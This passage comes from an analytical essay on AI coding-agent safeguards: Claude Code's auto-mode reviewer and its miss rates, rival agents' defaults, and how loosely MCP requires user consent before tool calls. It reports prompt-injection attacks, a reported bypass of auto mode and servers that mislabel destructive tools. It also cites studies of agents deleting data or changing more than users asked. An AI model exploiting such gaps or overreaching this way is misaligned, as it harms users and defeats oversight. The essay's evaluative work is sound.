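The branch deletion reaches the reviewer, which should block it because the request was vague, deletion is hard to undo, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

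The user can overrule many blocks, but has to be specific. Telling Claude "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared version history, changes nothing unless the user also names the branch. The user can also say "don't push", and the reviewer will then block every push until the user lifts the ban. Unlike a written rule, this ban can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, because the reviewer has to find it in the conversation each time.

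Two further checks deal with problems the reviewer could miss. One scans web pages, files and tool results before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if something looks like planted instructions. The other applies when Claude delegates part of the work to another agent. Claude's instructions look like a user's to that second agent, so every task would seem authorized. The reviewer therefore examines the assignment before the second agent starts, the agent's actions as it works, and its report at the end.

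Convenience also shaped the reviewer in auto mode, so an automated safeguard evidently faces some of the same pressure as a permission prompt. The reviewer's fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of real violations. Anthropic added a slower stage that cut false alarms to about a twentieth of their previous level, and accepted a rise in missed violations to 17%. That may be the right choice, since users who kept running into false alarms could go back to bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

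### From an alternative to bypass mode to the default

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, presenting it as a safer alternative to bypass mode but still recommending that users run it in an isolated environment. It also conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. Five months later, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, regardless of how carefully users reviewed actions.

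| Who | Starting mode in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Auto mode, from August 14, 2026 |
| Enterprise plans, direct API customers and customers of cloud providers | Auto mode, since some time between late August and mid-November 2026 |
| Organizations with the HIPAA configuration for health data | Permission prompts |
| Automated runs with nobody at the keyboard | Manual mode, which refuses anything that would need approval |

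The second row combines Anthropic's current documentation with Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), for which Soldani checked the documentation on November 12. Both sources describe interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions that use an older, unsupported model start with prompts.

Anthropic left users' own choices of starting mode in place, so the change reached few of the people who had already switched off the prompts. Anthropic first built auto mode for users who start every session in bypass mode, but they still have no reviewer unless they agree to switch. The new default is stricter for users who had kept the prompts but added a broad Python rule, because auto mode ignores that rule.

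On August 7, Anthropic also stopped charging Claude Code users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra computation the reviewer needs. The charge might have given customers a reason to switch the safeguard off.

### How good is the evidence that auto mode is safer?

Anthropic's main evidence is the study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands while auto mode caught 89%. Unlike the testers, auto mode did no worse as sessions lengthened. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped barely more commands than auto mode alone, while keeping every interruption.

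The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know on what. Developers guarding their own code are probably more careful, but to match auto mode they would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent experiment by Yan that also counts against human approval. In a simulated day of agent actions, 113 people supervised the agent through approval of each action, automated review, or policies they had written. The written policies blocked less overreach than the other two methods, and people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

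From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

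This comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show which mode had more harmful sessions overall. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the system flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode, rates of 6.3% and 2.4% would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions. Auto mode would look much safer while causing slightly more harm. The comparison could equally understate auto mode's advantage, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

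Outside testers also found gaps in auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's reviewer in response. The reviewer's overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. In the Trajectory Labs test of prompt injection, most of the protection came from Claude's models rather than from auto mode.

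Anthropic produced or paid for nearly all of this evidence, but independent researchers also find that people approve without looking. The tester study shows that auto mode protects an inattentive user better, but it can't show the same for someone who reads every command. The 17% miss rate on real cases matters more to that person. That rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

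### What rival agents do by default

If competition on convenience removes safeguards, other makers' agents should also start with few checks. The table shows what happens when an agent wants to run an ordinary command in the user's project. The entries for Gemini CLI, Mistral Vibe, OpenCode and Pi come from Barbaste and colleagues, who read the July 2026 versions.

| Agent | Default | Main way to loosen or tighten it |
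|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A second model reviews the command | Bypass mode, or prompts and a sandbox |
| Codex | The command runs in a sandbox without network access, and the user decides on exceptions | Full Access, or Auto-review for the exceptions |
| Gemini CLI | The user gets a prompt | A mode that approves everything, or a read-only mode |
| Mistral Vibe | The user gets a prompt, except for simple read-only commands | A setting that skips prompts, or a read-only mode |
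| OpenCode | The command runs | Rules that ask or forbid |
| Pi | The command runs with all the user's permissions | An extension that asks or isolates |

OpenCode asks for permission in only a few situations, such as when the agent tries to access files outside the project or read a file that typically holds passwords, or when it seems stuck in a loop.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Cursor's Auto-Run mode and a mode in GitHub's Copilot CLI among those that can skip all approvals. The Cursor representative said developers could choose to be asked every time, which suggests that Cursor may not ask every time by default.

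Two of Google's agents have different default safeguards. Gemini CLI asks before each action, while Antigravity runs terminal commands without asking and with its sandbox off. A company's general attitude to safety therefore doesn't determine its defaults. Google may expect the two products to have different users, or its teams may have disagreed.

A snapshot of defaults can't show whether safeguards were removed, because a missing check may never have existed. Pi's developers, for example, rejected built-in checks on principle. Barbaste and colleagues record a few changes over time, and not all of them reduced checks. OpenCode has a second permission system that denies actions unless a rule allows them, the reverse of its usual default. OpenAI added a reviewer to Codex and kept the sandbox on.

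### Did users choose agents with fewer prompts?

Users clearly like working without interruptions. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, Willison told a room of Claude Code enthusiasts that they should always use bypass mode, and they cheered. They did not cheer when he then told them never to use it. He said he got enormous value from agents with few restrictions but was deeply worried about the risks.

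Popularity is harder to interpret. Barbaste and colleagues describe OpenCode, which allows most actions, as the dedicated coding agent with the most stars on GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow. But OpenCode is also open source, and a star doesn't show that somebody uses a program, or why. The popularity of OpenClaw, a personal assistant that took off in early 2026, is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It came without isolation, but it also let people reach an agent through their usual messaging channels, which coding agents mostly didn't offer. Its developers also included approval steps for some browser and plugin actions.

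Anthropic has advertised convenience. When it announced the sandbox, it complained that constantly clicking "approve" slows development down, and it launched auto mode as a way to run longer tasks with fewer interruptions. In August, it said that users of auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans submitted about 25% more sets of code changes. These customers had chosen auto mode, so they may have been more productive to begin with. Each time, Anthropic also advertised safety, which it could hardly have done for bypass mode.

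None of this shows that anyone left Claude Code because of its prompts. Many developers could have moved their work to another agent without learning a new tool, since 91% of those Wu and colleagues surveyed used at least two agents and 74% used at least three. But an annoyed user could more easily stay and turn the prompts off with bypass mode. In the test, *f* counts only the buyers who leave, so bypass mode probably kept it low.

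The prompt could still have cost Anthropic money in another way. Newer models can work for hours, but only if they don't have to wait for someone to click. Anthropic wrote that auto mode makes models such as Claude Opus 5 more practical to leave running on large tasks. If agents do less work because they are waiting for approval, their maker can expect fewer customers to pay for a bigger plan. In the test's terms, the prompt would have lowered *m*, what each customer is worth, even if it drove nobody away. Anthropic would then have had a commercial reason to replace the prompt even if no rival was taking its customers.

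### Erosion or replacement?

On one reading, the demand for convenience weakened the convention. Users got tired of the prompt, makers gave them ways to skip it, and the company that had promised to keep users in the loop "at every step" eventually stopped asking. On the other reading, the prompt was a poor safeguard that lasted only because nobody had a better one, and Anthropic replaced it when automated review was good enough.

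The second reading fits Claude Code better, at least for typical users. Anthropic didn't make bypass mode the default, even though it was the most convenient option and a quarter of sessions already used it. Instead, Anthropic built a reviewer, kept paying to run it, and made the prompts return when the reviewer blocks too much. A company competing on convenience alone would have had little reason to do this.

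But convenience probably influenced which replacement became the default. Willison wrote in March that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection, because they don't give the same answer every time. He wanted agents to run by default in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He pointed out, for example, that auto mode's default rules let the agent install the packages a project lists, though an attacker may have tampered with one of them. Such an attack had hit LiteLLM, a widely used package, the morning he wrote.

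In August, Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also described an attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which a package's instructions tell the agent to download test files with a tool that secretly steals data. After Rehberger reported getting past auto mode later that month, Willison agreed with him that agents facing a possible attack are safe only in a sandbox.

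Codex shows that a maker can turn a sandbox on for everyone and still attract users. Anthropic also had a sandbox, which works together with auto mode, but left it off when it made auto mode the default. Anthropic had explained in the spring that a sandbox is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because users have to configure it for each new capability, and that it breaks tasks that need the network. These concerns are reasonable, but they are about convenience. Auto mode is better than the prompt for most users, though perhaps not the strongest protection Anthropic could have offered them.

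Users may also have lost chances to notice that an agent's work is going wrong, a loss Anthropic didn't measure. Permission prompts provide those chances even when the command itself is harmless, and auto mode removes most of them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a bad approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky command. Anthropic notes that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep going instead of asking clarifying questions, yet 57% of the developers wanted agents to pause when instructions are ambiguous.

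Attentive users can supervise an agent without relying on approval prompts. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often. They watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes off course. A beginner who starts in auto mode may not know when to step in.

### What other companies could reveal

Nearly all the detailed figures come from one company. OpenAI, Google, Cursor and the makers of open-source agents could publish comparable data, and some of it would distinguish between the two readings.

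| Data | Would suggest erosion | Would suggest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions with all checks off, month by month | It keeps rising even where automated review or a sandbox is available | It falls once users have a less tiresome safeguard |
| Serious accidents per 1,000 sessions, before and after a change of default | They rise | They fall |
| Customers gained and lost after a change of default | Makers that keep prompts lose customers and then drop every check | Customers stay, or makers lose them only to products with other safeguards |
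| Refusal rates for dangerous commands in users' own projects | Users caught most of them | Users approved most of them, as the testers did |

Companies would have to count accidents the same way and include those in sessions that no safety system flagged. It would be even better to randomly assign new users to approval prompts, automated review or a sandbox, then compare the damage, the work completed and how many users switch the safeguard off. OpenAI could do this with Codex, which already has versions of all three.

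Google could provide the most direct test of competition's effect. In July 2026, Gemini CLI still asked for approval before each action, a month before Claude Code began dropping such prompts. If Google found that users left for Claude Code after August 14 and said the prompts were why, it would have evidence that convenience decides sales. Google's response would matter as much as the losses, because it could either approve every action by default, as its bypass mode does, or turn on the sandbox Gemini CLI already has.

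## Did MCP's consent convention travel with the protocol?

MCP gave Anthropic more influence over its rivals than any maker of a coding agent has over its own, because they adopted the standard it wrote. The first version already advised applications to ask users before running tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, a fourfold increase within the year. This isn't a count of users, since automated systems download the same kit many times. The protocol clearly spread, as 20 of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index supported it, but its advice about consent spread much less.

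### A connection works even if nobody asks the user

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up a company's issue tracker, and the model decides to close a ticket. The application sends the tracker's server a message naming the tool and the ticket. If the message has the wrong format, the server returns an error and the ticket stays open, so the developer finds out at once. The July 2026 revision made the format stricter for remote servers. The application must also put the tool's name in a header, and servers reject any request whose header and body don't match, according to the announcement of the draft in May (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

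The server receives the same message and closes the ticket whether or not the application asked the user first. The message has no field to show that a person agreed, and adding one wouldn't prove much, because the application could fill it in itself. A developer who leaves the question out still has a working product, and perhaps a more convenient one.

### SHOULD, MUST and "must"

*Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July version of the chapter on tools, says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls. Applications should also make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and show the user "confirmation prompts". But the chapter adds that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model". It later recommends asking for confirmation on "sensitive operations", which leaves it unclear whether an application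 should ask about every call or only the risky ones.

In internet standards, the capitalized word MUST marks an absolute requirement, and a program that ignores it doesn't conform. SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. An application that never asks the user can therefore still conform to MCP.

The overview in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) sounds stricter. The maintainers wrote that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and they explain on the same page that such words have their special meaning only in capitals. *Options, Not Clicks* treats the sentence as a requirement, as most readers probably would. The maintainers also conceded that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The draft of the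 next revision keeps both the consent sentence and the concession.

MCP's advice to keep a human in the loop has barely changed since the first version in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and twelve minor changes between November 2025 and July 2026. Several add new mandatory rules (MUSTs) for how applications log in to servers, but none strengthens the advice to ask before running a tool.

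The flexible wording was defensible, because a rule that a person MUST approve every call would have prohibited auto mode, which presumably handles many MCP tool calls without asking the user. Anthropic has thus moved away from the confirmation prompts it recommended to everyone else, although users can still interrupt Claude or forbid particular tools.

### What 1,723 applications did

*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined how open-source developers handled the choice. The researchers ran 46 searches on GitHub, the last in June 2026, and found 21,355 projects. After removing very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, they had 6,994 left. Many of these were MCP servers or had nothing to do with MCP, so they used GPT-5 to read files from each project and pick out the applications. GPT-5 correctly classified 65 of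 the 68 projects that they had also sorted by hand.

The researchers then studied 50 applications closely to identify the kinds of control developers had built. One was an approval step, which holds each tool call until the user allows or refuses it. Another was an on/off list, which lets the user choose in advance which servers or tools the model may use. The researchers used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to look for the same controls in the remaining applications. Its labels were 96.5% accurate when they checked 30 more applications by hand.

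| Practice | Share of applications |
|---|---|
| Uses an official MCP software kit | 81.1% |
| Keeps a log | 90.8% |
| Has an on/off list | 77.2% |
| Has an approval step | 37.2% |
| Has neither an on/off list nor an approval step | 20.0% |

Using Anthropic's protocol, and even its official kit, evidently didn't lead most developers to ask users for approval. Even if every application with an approval step also used an official kit, about 44% of all applications would use a kit and have no approval step. NextChat, for example, uses the official kit and passes the model's requests straight to the tools. ChatMCP's developers wrote their own connection code, but their application shows a dialog that the user has to answer before each call.

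The MCP specification explicitly recommends confirmation prompts, but it defines no approval message, no standard dialog and no way to record or withdraw a user's permission, so developers had to design these themselves. Majeed and colleagues write that MCP doesn't specify any approval mechanism that should come before a tool runs. Taken literally, this conflicts with the specification's recommendation, but it is correct in the narrower sense that the specification doesn't define how approval should work.

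The 37.2% figure may understate how common approval steps are among assistants. Only 68.7% of the applications are assistants that people use to get things done. The others are mostly tools for developers, such as testing programs, or software that manages servers, and some of these may have no user to ask. Even if all the approval steps were in assistants, only about 54% of assistants would have one. The model also read at most 20 files per question, so it may have missed some approval steps.

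On the other hand, the study checks the code for an approval step and doesn't measure how often users see it. Some applications let a user choose "always" at the first prompt and never ask about that tool again. The figure is therefore closest to the share of applications that offer approval. The share in which approval protects users is presumably lower, because people readily approve prompts without reading them.

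Most developers did give users some control. On/off lists are more than twice as common as approval steps, and the most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, is a log and an on/off list with no approval step. Such a list is a form of advance consent. It works well for a tool that does one harmless thing, but a user who switches on a whole issue tracker to look up tickets may also have allowed the model to close them. This matters more as tools become more powerful. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public MCP tools, in which the share of use going to tools that can change things, rather than only read them, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

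Dislike of interruptions can't be the whole explanation, because developers also failed to agree on a configuration file name, which interrupts nobody. Of the applications that list their servers in a file, only 30.7% use the most common name, "mcp.json". A shared name would help security tools identify an application's servers, but the application can connect to them whatever the file is called. Developers seem to have converged only where a mismatch would break something.

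### The largest products

Open-source projects on GitHub don't represent the products most people use. The study counts a project with ten stars the same as one with thousands, and it leaves out closed products such as Claude Desktop. Although most applications don't ask for consent, most MCP tool calls could still pass through ones that do.

*Options, Not Clicks* describes how two popular products, Cursor and Claude Code in its default mode, asked for permission in spring 2026. Both had fairly precise permissions for their built-in abilities, but for MCP tools they mostly offered a choice between allowing a tool once and always allowing it. A user who always allows a file-search tool so that it can look through a sales folder has also let it search the rest of the computer. Some applications can limit such a permission to one project, but that only determines when the tool runs without asking,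 and the tool can still reach outside the project.

On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, the paper's system for granting limited permissions let through 98.3% of harmless calls without prompting the user and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. The system's inventors ran these tests themselves. The system sits between the application and the server and needs no change to MCP, so any application maker could have built something similar.

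*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven well-known applications in November 2025 and found that their protection differed widely. Cursor failed all four tests, while Claude Desktop failed none outright. Five of the seven did not automatically check the tool descriptions that servers send them.

### What might have made consent stick

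MCP's maintainers had several ways to give the advice more force. The table shows which were in place when they published the July 2026 specification.

| Measure | In place by July 28, 2026? | Did it make applications ask before tool calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on by default in the official kits | Apparently not | No |
| Conformance tests | Yes | No, they test messages between programs |
| Consent rule for installing local servers | Yes | No, it covers installation only |
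| Review of connectors for a directory | Yes, at Anthropic | No, it checks connectors, not applications |
| Governance by a foundation | Yes, since December 2025 | No, the advice stayed a SHOULD |

The kits' default settings were probably the biggest missed opportunity. An official kit could refuse to run any tool until the developer supplies a function that asks the user. A developer could still supply one that always answers yes, but only on purpose. NextChat's code shows that the kit it used had no such barrier, and the maintainers didn't announce one with the July kits. At least 748 applications in the study used a kit and had no approval step. If half of those had kept a default approval step, the share of applications with one would have risen from 37% to at least 59%.

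Such a default would have broken existing applications when they updated, and it makes little sense for programs that run unattended overnight. The maintainers could have let developers of those programs switch it off with a clearly named setting, much as Anthropic did with "dangerously-skip-permissions".

A conformance test checks whether a program does what the specification requires. *SDKs Tiering System* (Harper and Weinberger, 2025) proposed in October 2025 to rank the official software development kits (SDKs) in three tiers, partly by such tests. An SDK must pass all of the tests to reach the top tier and 80% of them to reach the second. July's specification was the first for which most changes to the protocol needed a matching test, according to Carleton (2026), an Anthropic engineer who leads much of this work.

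MCP's conformance tests cover only what another program can observe. *Conformance Tests Required for Final SEPs* doesn't require a test for a rule about what an application shows its user, only a written reason for leaving it out. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the formal way to change MCP.) An SDK that ignores a SHOULD gets a warning rather than a failure, and the new requirement doesn't apply to older rules. panyam's *Conformance Coverage*, which lists what the tests include, says they skip the rule that applications should show a meaningful error when a server refuses to register them, because this is "UI/DX behavior, not protocol-observable". A test for consent would run into the same problem, since a test server can't see whether a dialog appeared on the user's screen.

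In September, after the July specification, Carleton presented hosted tests that companies can run on finished applications as well as kits. As conformance tests, they presumably have the same blind spot. Someone would have to examine the application itself, as would happen in the certification program that Huang and colleagues recommend for MCP applications.

Some applications let a user add an MCP server with one click on a web page. If the server runs on the user's own computer, that click can make the application run a command, which could do anything the user can. In July 2025, Delimarsky proposed a safeguard in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (SEP-1024). Before running the command, the application MUST display it in full with a warning, wait for the user to approve it, offer a way to cancel, and stop if the user says no. The proposal has final status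 and isn't among the changes made after November 2025, so the maintainers had presumably settled it by then.

Here they were willing to make consent mandatory even though no other program can observe it. The rule interrupts a user once per server, whereas a prompt for every tool call might do so dozens of times a day. It was also easier to agree on because Cursor and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code already had such dialogs before the standard required them. Delimarsky admits that users may approve a malicious command anyway and that applications may implement the dialog badly. Nobody seems to have measured how many applications comply.

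Anthropic's security guidance of November 2025 used MUST for consent in a third situation. Some MCP servers pass requests on to another company's service, and one application could exploit the access a user had granted to a different one. Such servers MUST get the user's consent separately for each application, which is another question users rarely see.

Anthropic's directory of reviewed connectors can't make an application ask for the user's consent, but review could help indirectly. Servers can label their tools, for example as read-only, and an application could use the labels to ask only before risky calls. The specification requires applications to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious server could label a destructive tool as harmless. If the directory checked the labels, applications could ask less often and focus on the risky calls.

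MCP has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, since December 2025. In May, the foundation's *MCP Is Growing Up* (2026) presented the July revision as making MCP easier to run, reason about and extend. A neutral owner probably makes rivals more comfortable building on the protocol, but most of the industry had adopted it before the transfer.

The foundation alone could hardly have required applications to ask for consent. According to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the Core Maintainers accept or reject each proposal, and look for a working prototype, a clear benefit and community support. Anyone who wanted to turn the advice on tool calls into a requirement would normally need a working group to sponsor the change, and then the Core Maintainers' approval. Anthropic could have set a stricter rule more easily in November 2024, when it wrote the first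 version, though doing so might have put off some of the developers it hoped to attract.

### Advice that the maintainers gave up on

The July specification also deprecated two features that had relied on good behavior, so new applications shouldn't use them. One, called Roots, lets an application tell a server which folders to work in. Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, explains that this list was only informational. A server could ignore it, and a developer would have been wrong to assume that a listed folder was safe. The maintainers now want servers to receive their limits in other ways, such as through their own configuration, and Park advises developers to check that the application, a gateway or a sandbox enforces those limits.

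Sampling lets a server ask the application's model to generate text. The specification said in lower case that users "must explicitly approve" such requests. Park writes that it was unclear whether the server or the application was responsible for the approval screen, the choice of model and the cost, and cites this confusion as a reason for dropping the feature.

Responsibility for consent to tool calls is clearer than it was for Roots, since the specification assigns it to the application. But as with Roots, the protocol does nothing if the application ignores it. The maintainers could retire Roots because servers had better ways to set limits. They have no comparable replacement for asking the user, which may be one reason the advice is still in the specification.

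### Authorization can block a connection

Authorization determines whether an application may use a server on a particular user's behalf. Like consent prompts, it is optional in MCP, but a server's owner can require it. For example, a bank that runs an MCP server can require every request to include an access token, which the user gets by logging in. If the token is missing, has expired or doesn't cover the requested action, the server refuses the request. An application whose developer skipped authorization can't use the bank's tools, and its users will notice immediately.

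Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the final July release, reports that people who implement MCP spend most of their integration time on authorization. A basic approval step takes far less work. In ChatMCP, the final check is only a few lines of code, which open a dialog and run the tool if the user agrees. If effort determined what developers built, approval steps would be more common than authorization. The study of 1,723 applications didn't count how many support authorization, so this comparison is based on where developers spend their time.

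The maintainers could also tighten authorization with testable rules. Since July, an application MUST check which login service has answered it, if the service identifies itself, and MUST NOT reuse one service's credentials with another. *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses* (Carleton, 2026) describes tests that run the official kits through such logins and simulate attacks on them.

Large organizations also care about it. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) points out that an MCP deployment can span several systems and organizations, each with its own data to protect. In *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026), a group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, and the research firm Gartner set out a public test of whether different companies' MCP authorization features work together "at enterprise scale". The test covers the extensions that let an employer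 manage its staff's access.

Authorization protects against different dangers, however. It can establish that an assistant may edit tickets for Maria, but not that Maria wants this ticket closed. If hidden instructions trick the assistant into closing it, the token is still valid. Authorization does limit what can go wrong, because a server can show an application only the tools that its token allows. An assistant with a read-only token never sees the tool for closing tickets, even in an application that never asks its user anything. Servers on the user's own computer usually don't go through this login process, so there is less opportunity to set such limits.

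### Questions that come from the server

MCP also lets a server send the user a question, and the July revision changed how this works. If an assistant calls a tool that deletes files, the server can reply with "Delete 3 files?" instead of a result. The application collects the user's answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. The server deletes nothing until it receives the answer. An application that can't handle the question can't finish the task, so here a missing feature does block the action.

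Supabase, a company that hosts databases, plans to use this feature. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, said in the release announcement that Supabase's tools will be able to check with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. The company had wanted the feature for some time, but the older design was hard to combine with how it runs its servers.

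Having servers ask users for consent could spread the practice the same way authorization spread, with server owners requiring it and applications having to support it. But the server can't verify that a person answered, so an application could let the model reply "yes". A server also asks only if its developer built that in, which a careless or malicious developer won't do. The approach therefore suits a reputable company that wants to protect its own customers from an assistant that acts without their approval.

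### The four conditions applied to MCP

| Condition | Message format | Authorization for remote servers | Asking before tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can see whether it is there | Yes, calls fail without it | Yes, the server can refuse | Users can, but servers can't |
| It is cheap to copy | Yes, the kits supply it | No, it takes most of the integration time | Yes, in a basic form |
| Customers or regulators ask for it | Yes, every server needs it | Yes, especially server owners and large companies | Little sign of it |
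| It doesn't inconvenience users | Yes | Mostly, since users log in only occasionally | No, if it asks about every call |

Visibility gave the consent convention only limited help. Users can see whether an application asks before running a tool, but they can't easily see how much they permit by clicking "always allow". The company whose data is at stake may be the server's owner, which can't see whether an application asks and so can't favor those that do.

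Most open-source developers left out the consent dialog, even though a simple one takes little effort to add (in the test's terms, *c* is close to zero). Many give their software away, so they have no sales to gain from adding a safeguard and face little risk of a penalty. The race to the top depends on customers who can take their money elsewhere, and a large share of MCP developers have no such customers.

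Where MCP has paying customers, they seem to have asked mainly for reliability and access control. Most companies quoted in the July announcement say their servers will be easier to run at scale, and several mention identity or governance. Supabase is the clearest exception. No measure in force by December 2026 required an ordinary MCP application to ask before each tool call.

The popularity of on/off lists fits the pessimists' view that safeguards survive more easily if they don't interrupt users. It also fits a more favorable reading, in which developers judged that one considered choice in advance protects them better than repeated dialogs. The study can't separate these explanations, because it recorded what developers built and not why. For the same reason, it can't show how many of the 638 applications with an approval step have one because of Anthropic's advice.
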